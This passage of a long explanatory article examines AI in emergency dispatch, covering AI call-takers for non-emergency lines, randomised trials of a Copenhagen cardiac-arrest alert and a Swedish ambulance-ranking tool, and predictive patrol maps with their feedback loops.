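The call-taker's correction, that the caller was not shot, was in the record 51 seconds before the dispatcher assigned anyone and more than four and a half minutes before the eighth unit went out. If the timeline is right, the centre had the information in time, but it did not change the response. The family's lawyer, Zach Gottesman, describes an "enormous difference" between what the centre knew and what the officers on the road understood.

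The first entry, "Female shot at", could mean that a woman had fired at someone or that someone had shot a woman. The notes soon clarified which was meant, but the call still had the label "Shooting".

An incident label can stay wrong after someone corrects it in the notes, because dispatch software sets the priority from the label. Unless someone changes the label, an officer who joins the incident later sees the old priority first. The call-taker may think that adding a note is enough, while the dispatcher waits for the call-taker to reclassify the call. Crews driving fast to the scene may not reread the notes.

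The suit does not show that a different label would have saved Jordan. The caller said a woman had fired at him and then driven away, and the city could argue that this still justified an urgent response. The claim that staff had "almost five full minutes" to slow the officers down is also slightly overstated, since the note that the woman had left was made only about four minutes and 20 seconds before the collision.

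The complaint says the centre had overstated the seriousness of calls before. In 2022 a dispatch supervisor emailed to object to a "dramatic uptick" in calls coded "GUN" that did not justify the code. In June 2024 the centre classified a call about a BB gun as a drive-by shooting. Gottesman says officers now doubt what the centre tells them about urgency, which could be dangerous when a label is right.

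A copilot could make this worse by copying the first label into a summary, a map and the screens in the patrol cars, so that someone would have to correct every copy. But software could also help by flagging the contradiction between "Shooting" and "he was not shot". The warning would need to reach someone with the authority to change the label, and the crews would need a new message, since they could easily miss an edit to the record.

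Messages to crews can also fail to arrive. In Lorain County, Ohio, the family of police lieutenant Aaron Bober blames his death in November 2025 on a failed automated alert system, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Family of fallen Sheffield Village officer claim 911 failure*. Their lawsuit claims dispatchers did not switch to the manual backup. This case does not appear to involve AI either. The family's lawyer says a fire captain learned of the call from a separate app and telephoned the centre to confirm it. He could notice the failure only because he had that second source.

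### AI that answers the non-emergency line

Lake County, Indiana, uses an AI call-taker, AVA, for non-emergency calls. It handled more than 35,000 of them within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Lake County Emergency Communications answers more than 670,000 calls a year in total. A system like AVA helps decide whether a caller reaches an officer at all, while other AI in the chain changes what the officer knows about the caller.

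KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026) includes a demonstration of both outcomes in Washington state. A woman whose purse was stolen from her car answers some questions and receives a link to an online report. Another caller says she thinks she is following a drunk driver, and the software marks the call as a potential emergency and transfers her to a dispatcher.

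The harder cases are emergencies that callers describe as routine. In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI call-taker called Lezle told some people who called about car crashes to file a report online, although the centre always sends an officer to a crash. A dispatcher quoted in Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* says this happened "in the very, very beginning". Dispatchers report such errors to administrators, who fix them or pass them to the programmer. Taylor does not report how many callers were affected or whether anyone was hurt.

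Lezle transfers callers who use trigger words such as "emergency", "breathing" and "fire". This is simple and fast, but it depends on the caller using one of these words and the software recognising it. San Diego County's system considers the caller's whole statement instead of checking for keywords, according to Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*. If it can't classify a call, it puts the caller in a queue for a dispatcher. That is a sensible default, although callers sent to dispatchers on one day waited an average of 128 seconds, down from 211 a year earlier.

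New Orleans lets AI answer some 911 calls, mainly about car crashes, according to the Orleans Parish Communication District's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026). Many people may call about the same crash, so filtering out repeat calls saves a lot of work. But the filter could also remove a call about a second crash nearby, or about a passenger nobody else has seen.

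Centres differ in how much they check the AI's work. Staff in Brown County, Wisconsin, monitor all of the AI's calls in real time, according to Goska's *Brown County dispatch employs AI to answer non-emergency calls*. In Anoka County, Minnesota, dispatchers check that the details in the transcripts are accurate, according to FOX 9's *Anoka County AI*. A transcript check will find a wrongly routed crash report but may miss a word that the software never transcribed. In Arlington County, Virginia, callers can opt out at several points, but calls that the AI handles successfully end without reaching a call-taker, according to *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*.

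The figures centres give reporters mostly measure workload. Volusia County, Florida, claims its system resolved 98.5% of non-emergency reports, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*. The figure doesn't show how many callers needed urgent help and didn't get it, since a report might count as resolved when the caller hangs up with a link to an online form.

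Emergency centres also missed callers before they used AI. In Summit County, Ohio, an AI call-taker answered more than 550 non-emergency calls in two and a half hours during a storm. A deputy director of the centre told Murrey (*Hundreds of calls in minutes?*) that some calls would never have been answered in the past. A fair test would therefore compare the emergencies that the AI fails to transfer with those that centres miss when callers give up waiting.

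A centre could estimate the first number by having call-takers listen to a random sample of calls that the AI closed and check whether the same callers later rang 911. The sample would have to be large because missed emergencies are probably rare. If reviewers found none in 500 calls, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, a standard approximation for the upper 95% limit). That would be 210 missed emergencies in 35,000 closed calls. To lower the limit to 35, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 calls and find no missed emergencies.

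## Alerts and rankings tested on live emergency calls

Checking a sample of closed calls can show how often AI misses an emergency, but not whether officers decide better with its advice. To find that out, researchers have to show the advice on some live calls, chosen at random, and hide it on the rest. Two teams have published such trials in emergency medical dispatch. In Copenhagen, an alert for cardiac arrest made no clear difference to how many arrests dispatchers recognised. In central Sweden, dispatchers mostly followed a ranking of waiting patients, and their choices may have improved a little.

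### Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alert

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and receives about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers, mostly nurses with some paramedics, answer the calls and send the units. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the years before the trial they failed to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests during the call. A dispatcher who recognises an arrest can tell the caller how to give chest compressions, and each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%.

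The service commissioned a start-up to build software that would monitor every call and alert the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. A speech recogniser turned the call into text, and another model used everything said so far to estimate the probability of an arrest, updating the estimate every second. For example, a woman might say after 20 seconds that her husband has collapsed, confirm when asked at 40 seconds that he is unconscious, and mention at 60 seconds that his lips are blue. The estimate would rise each time, and the alert would appear once the estimate passed a fixed threshold.

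The model used the dispatcher's questions as well as the caller's answers, so it was not a fully independent second opinion. A dispatcher who suspected an arrest would ask about breathing and consciousness, which could make the software more likely to classify the call as an arrest. An earlier version also used background sound, since gasping is a strong sign of cardiac arrest. Passing buses and scraping chairs set off too many false alarms, so the developers restricted the final version to words. They trained it on Danish calls from 2014, and it missed more arrests when the caller spoke another language or a heavy dialect, or was not in the room with the patient.

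Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the software on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever it detected a possible arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see an alert. In one group, a conspicuous notice appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the other, the software only logged when the notice would have appeared, so dispatchers could not tell a hidden alert from no alert. The researchers then used Denmark's cardiac arrest register to identify the patients who really had an arrest, and counted how many of those arrests the dispatchers had recognised.

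| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time until the software detected the arrest | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Mean time until the dispatcher recognised it | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Calls with resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

Recognition was 2.6 percentage points higher with alerts (p = 0.15). If the alerts had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. A standard test on the published counts gives about 23%, and both figures are well above the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the same counts runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

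The paper contains some reporting errors. One sentence swaps the counts of recognised arrests, giving 304 for the group that saw alerts and 296 for the group that did not, and a table has 93.7% instead of 93.1%. The counts above are almost certainly correct, because they match the percentages in the main result and the reported 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert.

The trial was also less able to find a benefit than its size suggests. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a 10-point improvement in recognition, the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier study of recorded calls. But the trial included only calls in which the software had detected an arrest, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without an alert, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points.

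Dispatchers who saw the alert took just as long to recognise an arrest as those who did not. This result is harder to explain, because the software detected arrests about 20 seconds before dispatchers did. An alert could therefore have saved time even when the dispatcher would have recognised the arrest anyway.

Another limitation of the trial is that the software processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls, because its servers were too small. The missing 25% were spread evenly over arrests and other calls, so they should not have biased the comparison. They still matter to anyone considering relying on such a tool, because a dispatcher who sees no alert cannot tell whether the software has found nothing or has stopped working.

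The researchers also excluded 4,588 of the 5,242 calls after randomising them, mainly because the patient turned out not to have had a cardiac arrest. The other exclusions were repeat calls, requests from the police, arrests that an ambulance crew had witnessed, and calls where someone had started resuscitation before phoning. These exclusions make sense for a study of how often dispatchers recognise real arrests, but they leave out the commission errors that alerts might cause. Nearly two-thirds of the false alerts, shown and hidden combined, concerned patients who got a full cardiac arrest response. Blomberg and colleagues do not compare shown and hidden alerts on this point, so it is unclear whether seeing a false alert made a dispatcher more likely to send a full response.

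### Why four in five alerts were false

The software's accuracy looks impressive at first. It detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests (its sensitivity) and correctly raised no alert in 97.4% of other calls (its specificity). Both figures were almost the same as in the earlier study of recorded calls, so the model did not get worse when it moved to live ones. Even so, fewer than one alert in five was right, because cardiac arrests are rare. The share of true alerts follows from four steps:

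1. The 169,049 calls included 1,110 arrests, or 0.7%. The other 167,939 were something else.
2. The software detected 85.0% of the arrests, which gives about 944 true alerts (0.85 × 1,110).
3. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls, which gives about 4,366 false alerts (0.026 × 167,939).
4. The share of alerts that were true is therefore 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366), or about 18%.

Dispatchers working by their own judgement recognised fewer arrests, 77.5%, but their specificity was 99.6%, so they almost never mistook another call for an arrest. When they suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. For half of the software's alerts to be true at the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to be about 99.4%. That improvement of two percentage points would remove nearly four-fifths of the false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to any copilot that searches all calls for a rare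 emergency, however modern its model. A supplier that quotes only sensitivity therefore leaves out specificity, which determines how often officers will see a false alarm.

Useful alerts were even rarer for an individual dispatcher. According to Zicari and colleagues, the centre had about 65 dispatchers, who each handled 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year. Over the 16-month trial, they saw 2,581 alerts in total. That is roughly 40 per dispatcher, of which about 7 were true. Most of the true alerts concerned arrests that the dispatcher would have recognised anyway. If the dispatchers who saw alerts would otherwise have missed 9.5% of arrests, as those who saw no alerts did, then about 30 alerts, or one in 85, could have revealed an arrest they would have missed. A dispatcher could easily have worked through the whole trial without receiving such an alert.

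Blomberg and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert. The dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, including 22 that they missed with an alert on screen and 32 that they missed when the alert was hidden. The service would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses to patients who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised.

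Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what else the crews would have been doing. Blomberg and colleagues describe the extra demand as a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens, from 56,449 to 57,968. That figure may understate the burden, because a full response also includes a car with a doctor on board, and a city presumably has far fewer of those than ambulances. Zicari and colleagues put survival after cardiac arrest outside hospital at generally below 10%, so 54 recognised arrests would mean about five survivors, some of whom might have lived anyway. Other patients could also have benefited from starting resuscitation 20 seconds sooner.

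Zicari and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring dispatchers to follow the alerts, arguing that more people can be expected to die if dispatchers can ignore them. That is true only if the extra responses don't delay help for anyone else, and the same assessment warns that false alarms could cause such delays. The trial didn't measure survival or delays to other patients. Its organisers told the assessors that a study of survival would need several centres or about eight years.

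Copenhagen's emergency service put the software into routine use in autumn 2020, after the trial had ended but before its results appeared in January 2021. The alert had outperformed dispatchers on recorded and live calls, but the service adopted it without evidence that it improved what the dispatchers did.

### Sweden's ranking of low-priority patients

A copilot can also help Swedish dispatchers cope with a shortage of ambulances. The MADLAD trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), tested software for use when an ambulance becomes free and at least two patients are waiting for it. It ran from February 2021 to December 2024 in Uppsala and, for the last six months, in neighbouring Västmanland. The two regions have about half a million people and 32 ambulances at peak hours. The trial included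 only adults at priorities 2A and 2B, who need an ambulance but not lights and sirens.

When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher ticked the boxes beside the waiting patients and pressed a button to compare them. The software calculated a risk score for each patient and, at random, either showed or hid the result. When the result was shown, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest score, red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was lower. The dispatcher could click the mark for more detail. With or without the mark, she was then supposed to confer with the nurses who had assessed the patients before sending the ambulance to the patient she thought needed it most.

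The score combines information that nurses have already entered during the call. The model has 2,367 inputs, and about 60% of them record whether a particular word or two-word phrase appears in the nurse's notes. Most of the rest are answers to the centre's standard questions, along with the patient's age and sex, the type of call, the location and the time. A technique called gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees from past cases, with each new tree correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. The software uses this method to estimate the probability of four outcomes, which count towards the final score in the ratio 4:2:1:1:

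- The ambulance crew finds something abnormal in its first check of the patient's airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness (half of the score).
- The crew drives the patient to hospital with lights and sirens (a quarter).
- The crew gives treatment, such as oxygen or medication, or warns the hospital in advance (an eighth).
- The patient enters hospital within 72 hours or dies within 30 days (an eighth).

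These weights reflect a judgement about who needs an ambulance first. A patient who is stable for now but will probably spend a week in hospital ranks below one who is likely to be struggling to breathe when the crew arrives.

The researchers had reason to think such a score could help. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, tested an earlier version on the records of Uppsala ambulance patients. Hospitals had admitted about half of the patients at every priority level, so the level a nurse assigned was almost useless for predicting admission. The study compared priorities and scores by concordance, which is roughly the probability that a measure ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For admission, critical care and death within two days, the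 nurses' priorities had values of 0.51 to 0.66, and scores based on the same calls had values of 0.70 to 0.79.

Spangler and colleagues judged the dispatchers' choices in the trial using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals and ambulance services calculate from vital signs such as pulse, temperature and consciousness. A choice was correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, based on the ambulance crew's first measurements or, if there were none, the hospital's. Choosing any patient tied for the highest score was also correct, so choosing at random would have been right in 55.7% of cases, even though some comparisons involved more than two patients.

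In 1,245 comparisons, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time when they saw the ranking and 62.5% when they did not. The 5.8-point difference amounts to one extra correct choice in about 17 comparisons. The software nearly doubled the dispatchers' small margin over chance, from 6.8 points to 12.6. Both margins show how hard it is to rank patients by telephone once a nurse has decided that none is in immediate danger.

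### A result on the edge of significance

The p-value for this improvement was 0.047, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, but the result is fragile. Some patients had no complete set of vital signs, so Spangler and colleagues filled the gaps with plausible values, using a method that involves random draws. They report that changing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, could move the result from significant to not significant, and they ask readers not to treat the p-value as a pass or fail.

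The trial also ended early, with 1,245 usable comparisons rather than the 1,500 or so the researchers had calculated they needed, because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. That is less worrying than stopping because the result looked good, but it left the trial with less power than planned. A second measure, based on the four outcomes the model predicts, improved similarly, from 63.0% to 69.6% (p = 0.041). A third, the average gap in NEWS between the patient who got the ambulance and those who waited, favoured the software but was not significant (p = 0.086).

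The dispatchers may have interfered with the randomisation. They could see at once whether a comparison included a ranking, and the researchers expected some to try again if it did not. The software therefore gave the same patients the same assignment on a second attempt, but a dispatcher could get round this by adding another patient to the list. In the final groups, 660 comparisons showed the ranking and 585 did not. Of 350 comparisons that the researchers discarded, nearly all because the dispatcher had started another one before sending an ambulance, 200 had hidden the ranking, which suggests that some dispatchers wanted to see it. Spangler and colleagues found no sign that the patients in the two groups differed, but the pattern weakens the main advantage of a randomised trial.

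The choice of NEWS is also debatable. Spangler and colleagues chose it because the model had not learned from it directly, which was meant to avoid giving either the software or the dispatchers an unfair advantage. But they had also set the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the risk score behave like NEWS. When the software disagreed with dispatchers, it tended to favour patients with breathing difficulty, infection or fever, and elderly patients with general complaints. Breathing difficulty and fever show up directly in vital signs, but severe pain may not, so a dispatcher who sends the ambulance to a patient in severe pain with a normal pulse and temperature would count as wrong.

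The trial also left out the location-based decisions that make dispatch a regional problem. Dispatchers were told not to use the comparison if the patients' locations would affect the decision, if one patient was outdoors in the cold, or if health staff were already with one of them. During the trial, 12,650 eligible patients waited more than 30 minutes for an ambulance, but the final analysis covers only 2,764 patients. The result therefore applies to the minority of shortages in which the decision depended only on medical need.

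### How far Swedish dispatchers relied on the ranking

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the software's first choice in 80.9% of comparisons when they could see its ranking and in 54.0% when they could not. The difference of about 27 points is a better measure of the software's influence than the 80.9%, which includes cases in which dispatchers would have chosen the same patient without it.

In every 100 comparisons, the ranking changed about 27 choices and produced about 6 more correct ones. Some of the other changes replaced a right choice with a wrong one, cancelling out a gain elsewhere, and some made no difference because the patients had the same NEWS. A tool can therefore change many of the officers' choices while improving their accuracy only slightly. A centre that measured only how often its staff accepted the software's advice might mistake the change in their choices for an improvement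 in accuracy.

Spangler and colleagues also calculated that dispatch nurses would have been right 72.2% of the time, instead of 68.3%, if they had always followed the ranking. The 3.9-point gap comes entirely from the 19.1% of comparisons in which they overrode the software, so in those cases its choice was correct about 20 points more often than theirs (3.9 ÷ 0.191). Measured by NEWS, the overrides made decisions worse on average, which is evidence of under-reliance. But the nurses had spoken to the callers and may sometimes have had good reasons to override that vital signs do not capture.

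Dispatchers seem to have treated the mark as a recommendation and paid little attention to its confidence colour. They followed 81.7% of the red recommendations and 80.3% of the orange ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The red recommendations were correct in 78.5% of cases and the orange ones in 67.4%, so the colours should have helped dispatchers decide when to override.

This pattern combines mild automation bias with under-reliance. Following the software was usually reasonable, since even its orange recommendations were right more often than the average unaided choice. But the dispatchers wrongly trusted strong and weak recommendations equally. They overrode nearly a fifth of the red ones, where the software was most accurate, and accepted four-fifths of the orange ones, where their own judgement was more useful.

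It might have worked better to let the software decide the red cases and leave the orange ones to the dispatchers. Using the dispatchers' actual choices in the orange cases, the researchers estimated that 71.8% of choices would have been correct under this rule, almost the same as if the dispatchers had always followed the software. Dispatchers would still have made roughly half of the decisions. But the researchers calculated this after the fact, and the mark on the screen had already influenced the dispatchers' choices in the orange cases, so the rule would need its own trial.

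Dispatchers also decided faster with the ranking. The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding is tentative and needs follow-up. The time saved was small compared with a patient's typical wait of about half an hour, but it was a large change for dispatchers, whose decision time roughly halved. The ranking may have helped them settle easy cases without a long discussion, or it may have led them to cut short the conversation with the nurses that was supposed to check it. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not record what anyone said.

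Over the trial, dispatchers did not become better at choosing without the ranking, so they apparently did not learn from it. The odds that they followed it may have fallen by about 2% a month, which would roughly halve the odds over the whole trial, but the estimate was also compatible with no change (p = 0.07).

### Why dispatchers may have followed one tool and not the other

No one has tested why the Swedish ranking changed decisions while the Copenhagen alert apparently did not. Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no empirical study has investigated why the Copenhagen dispatchers did not act on the alerts. The following explanations are therefore hypotheses, and several may be true.

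The Copenhagen alerts and the Swedish recommendations differed most obviously in quality. About 18% of the alerts were right, compared with 72.2% of the recommendations. The two figures measure different things, since a random choice would have been right 55.7% of the time in Sweden, but they reflect what a dispatcher would experience. A dispatcher in Copenhagen would learn within weeks that most alerts were false, and she would usually be right to ignore one.

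Following the advice also used more resources in Copenhagen, where a dispatcher who acted on a false alert would send an ambulance and a doctor to someone who didn't need them. In Sweden, all the waiting patients needed an ambulance and one of them was going to get it anyway, so accepting the recommendation used no extra resources and spared the dispatcher an awkward choice between patients.

Timing may have mattered as much. The Copenhagen alert appeared unrequested, while the dispatcher was talking to a frightened caller and already forming her own view of what was wrong. The Swedish dispatchers had finished with the calls and had a free ambulance when they pressed a button to ask for a comparison. People may be more inclined to use an answer they asked for.

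Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), two of whom belonged to the Copenhagen trial team, emphasise in *To explain or not to explain?* that the alert came with no reason and no level of confidence. The dispatcher could not see which words had triggered it, and so could not judge whether it was sensible. This explanation is plausible, but the Swedish trial counts against the part about confidence, because dispatchers there had a confidence level and hardly used it. They could also click for more information about the risk assessment, but Spangler and colleagues do not report how often they did, so it is unclear whether reasons would help where colours did not.

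Other possible causes lie in how the service introduced the tool. The lead researcher presented it at four staff meetings, each with an hour of training, and the alerts then ran for a month before the trial began. Zicari and colleagues suggest that dispatchers might have seen the alert as a way to catch their failures. They also wonder whether the dispatchers, who had helped design it, preferred an alert that would put little pressure on them. Blomberg and colleagues believe in hindsight that they should have provided more training. That might have helped, although dispatchers who fully understood the software would also have known that four in five of its alerts were false.

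Another possibility is that the Copenhagen dispatchers may have acted on the alerts and still missed arrests. According to Amann and colleagues, dispatchers were supposed to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and could then disregard it if they suspected a false alarm. But bystanders often mistake a dying person's gasps for normal breathing. A dispatcher could follow the protocol, hear again that the patient was breathing, and reasonably conclude that the alert was wrong. The trial would count that as an unrecognised arrest, and a reader might assume the dispatcher had ignored the alert.

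The claim by Amann and colleagues that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted on" the alerts is too strong. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests for which they saw an alert, and the published results do not show what they did after each one. A better experiment would randomly vary the form of the alert within one centre. Some dispatchers could see only a warning, others the words that triggered it, and others a new question to ask the caller, such as how many seconds pass between breaths. Recordings of the calls would show whether dispatchers dismissed the alert or checked it and got a misleading answer.

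### Eighteen studies and two trials

These two trials are the only randomised ones in the latest review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026). The review searched six databases for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and included 18. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a broader review, also found few dispatch studies that tested a tool prospectively rather than on old records.

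Eleven of the 18 studies developed a model and tested it on data from the same source, without external validation on independent data from another place or service. External validation matters in dispatch because the wording of the notes, the order of the questions and the mix of patients differ between centres. The Swedish score, for example, relies on answers to a set of questions that only a few Swedish regions use.

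None of the 11 studies assessed calibration either, meaning whether predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of a heart attack, about ten of them should have one. A model that doubles everyone's risk is badly calibrated, even if it ranks patients in the right order. That might do little harm when a dispatcher is choosing between two people, but it would cause many unnecessary alerts if the software warned her whenever the predicted risk passed 10%.

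When researchers compared their models with human staff, the models were not always more accurate. In one study, the software classified 75.0% of cases correctly and dispatchers 76.8%. In another, the software was more accurate than call-centre specialists, 60.8% against 47.6%, because it overestimated the severity of fewer cases. But it also underestimated the severity of 8.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the specialists. A centre that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the software and might give too low a priority to a larger number of seriously ill patients.

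Lee and colleagues rate the Swedish trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns". These ratings fit the weaknesses in each trial, but they are not conclusive, because a single reviewer made them and the team added them only after the journal's referees asked. The review may also have missed recent work because it excluded conference papers and preprints, where much computer science research first appears.

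Even with that allowance, the evidence lags well behind the products that centres can now buy. Only two of the 18 studies used a large language model, the technology behind many current copilots, as their main system, and both relied on written scenarios or simulated calls. In one of them, GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the most urgent of several ambulance requests. Its choice matched that of a panel of paramedics in 76.5% of all cases and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous.

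## Predictive maps that position patrols and ambulances

The tools in those trials gave advice about calls already made. A predictive map can influence the response before anyone calls, by suggesting where patrols and ambulances should wait. If the nearest ambulance is waiting in the wrong part of town when a patient collapses, the dispatcher cannot make up the extra driving time, even with a perfect decision.

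### Dubai's Smart Security Mapping Platform

Dubai Police demonstrated a map of this kind, the Smart Security Mapping Platform, at the World Police Summit in November 2026. According to Gulf News, which saw the demonstration, a four-member police team built it with software from the mapping company Esri, and it has been in use for about seven years. It shows emergency reports as they come in, including burglaries, gas leaks and fights, and uses colours to mark which patrols are free.

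The AI features are much newer. The team added automatic recommendations for routes, waiting positions and changes to patrol areas only days before the summit. The routes account for traffic, road access and patrol availability. Khaleej Times lists incident patterns, population density and traffic density as factors in patrol coverage. If a patrol is busy when a second emergency arises in its area, operators can divide the area into smaller sections and let neighbouring patrols cover them.

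Hessa Al Muhairi, the police lieutenant who demonstrated the platform, said it supports a target of reaching emergencies within three minutes. Neither newspaper reports how often patrols meet the target or when the three minutes begin. Gulf News writes that the system helps officers cut response times, but the features had been running for only a few days and could hardly have produced evidence of that. The platform draws on about five years of operational data, which the police use to assess performance, monitor response times and allocate resources. This does not show that a model has learned to predict future incidents from the data, and neither newspaper explains how the software chooses a waiting position.

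Most of these claims come only from the demonstration. *Dubai Police showcases advanced security technologies at World Police Summit 2026* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, describes interactive maps and dashboards that help police identify trends in different places. It does not mention routes, waiting positions, patrol boundaries or the three-minute target. Reporters saw incidents appear with current timestamps, so the live feed seems real, but they did not see whether operators follow the suggestions on an ordinary shift or whether patrols arrive sooner when they do.

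### How a map chooses where units wait

Maps that recommend waiting positions generally combine a forecast of demand with a calculation of which positions would cover as much of that demand as possible.

The simplest forecast divides the city into zones and the week into hours, then averages past calls for each zone and hour. Suppose a zone produced 78 calls between 8 and 9 pm on Fridays over five years, or about 260 Fridays. The forecast for that hour is 78 ÷ 260 = 0.3 calls. If calls arrive independently, the chance of getting none is about 74% (e^−0.3). A patrol waiting there will usually see nothing happen even if the forecast is exactly right, so the crew can learn almost nothing about the map's accuracy from a single quiet hour.

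More elaborate forecasts give extra weight to recent events. PredPol, a product that police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used, treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected rate of incidents in region r at time t:

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

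Here μ is the region's usual rate, and the sum adds a temporary boost for each past incident, at time t_i. θ is the expected number of further incidents that each one triggers, and ω sets how fast the boost fades. With invented values of θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary would raise the expected rate by 0.02 incidents a day at first and by about half that a week later.

The second calculation is known as the maximal covering location problem. It chooses positions for k units so that they can reach as much of the expected demand as possible within a time limit T:

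$$\text{maximise } \sum_i d_i\, y_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_j = k, \quad y_i \le \sum_{j:\, t_{ji} \le T} x_j, \quad y_i \in \{0,1\}$$

The forecast supplies d_i, the expected number of calls in zone i. The software chooses x_j, the whole number of units that wait in zone j. The driving time from j to i is t_ji, and y_i equals 1 if at least one unit can reach zone i in time and 0 otherwise.

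For example, suppose a town has four zones and two units:

| Zone | Expected calls per hour | Zones a unit waiting here can reach in time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | A, B |
| B | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| C | 0.3 | B, C |
| D | 0.2 | D |

Units in B and D can reach all the expected calls, which average one an hour. Units in A and C, the two busiest zones and the obvious choice, can reach only 0.8 expected calls an hour because they cannot reach D. The best plan therefore leaves one unit waiting in the quietest zone, which an officer who has not seen the calculation might reasonably take for a mistake.

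However, this version assumes that both units are free. If the unit in B takes a call, the unit in D can reach only 0.2 of the expected demand. Software that recalculates will suggest moving the D unit to B, where it can reach 0.8, but this would leave D without cover. Swedish dispatchers face the same problem when sending a distant ambulance would leave its area without one.

A better version accounts in advance for units being busy. Suppose each unit is busy half the time, independently of the other. With units in B and D, each zone depends on a single unit, so on average they cover half the demand. With both units in B, at least one is free 75% of the time, so on average they cover 60% of the demand (0.75 × 0.8). In a town this busy, the software would permanently leave D without a unit, because the formula maximizes only total coverage. If the service thinks D's residents are entitled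 to some minimum cover, someone has to add a rule guaranteeing it.

The time limit is also a policy choice. With a three-minute limit, a zone counts as fully covered if a patrol can reach it in 2 minutes 59 seconds, but not at all if the trip takes two seconds longer. At an average of 40 km/h, a patrol covers two kilometres in three minutes, so a strict target can pull units towards dense districts and away from places they could have reached in four minutes.

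### When patrols create the data

The forecast's accuracy depends on the records used to make it, and police records depend partly on where the police go. Suppose two districts each have 10 incidents a week. Residents phone in 5 of them, and the police record the other 5 only if a patrol is present. The police have so far recorded 11 incidents in the first district and 10 in the second, and the town uses the map to send its only patrol to whichever district has more. The patrol then goes to the first district every week, so the police record 10 incidents a week there and 5 in the second, although both districts have the same number.

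In the first week the patrol goes to the first district, which gains 10 records while the second gains 5. The totals are now 21 and 15, so the patrol returns to the first district every week after that. After ten weeks the totals are 111 and 60. The first district has 65% of the records but half of the incidents, and the difference began with one extra record that could have been chance.

Ensign and colleagues modelled this kind of feedback as draws from an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, and its colour for a district. Every day someone draws a ball at random, a patrol goes to the district of that colour, and if it finds an incident, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. When patrols are the only source of records and two districts have equal crime rates, the balance of colours settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. If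 the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the patrol eventually goes only to the district with the higher rate.

The results of Ensign and colleagues only partly support the ten-week example. In their model, the patrol visits districts in proportion to their records, and if residents also phone in incidents, two equal districts drift back to an even split. With records of 11 and 10, the first district would get the patrol 52% of the time and about 51% of the new records, so its share of all records would fall. In the ten-week example, the lead keeps growing because the patrol always goes to the district with more records. That rule is plausible, since Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol as sending police each day to the areas with the highest predicted rates.

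When crime rates differ between districts, phoned-in reports reduce the error but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues ran their model on two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug offences. A fair division would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier district. Given only incidents that patrols found, the model sent 100% there. When phoned-in incidents are added and weighted equally, their formula gives about 60%. But that figure assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

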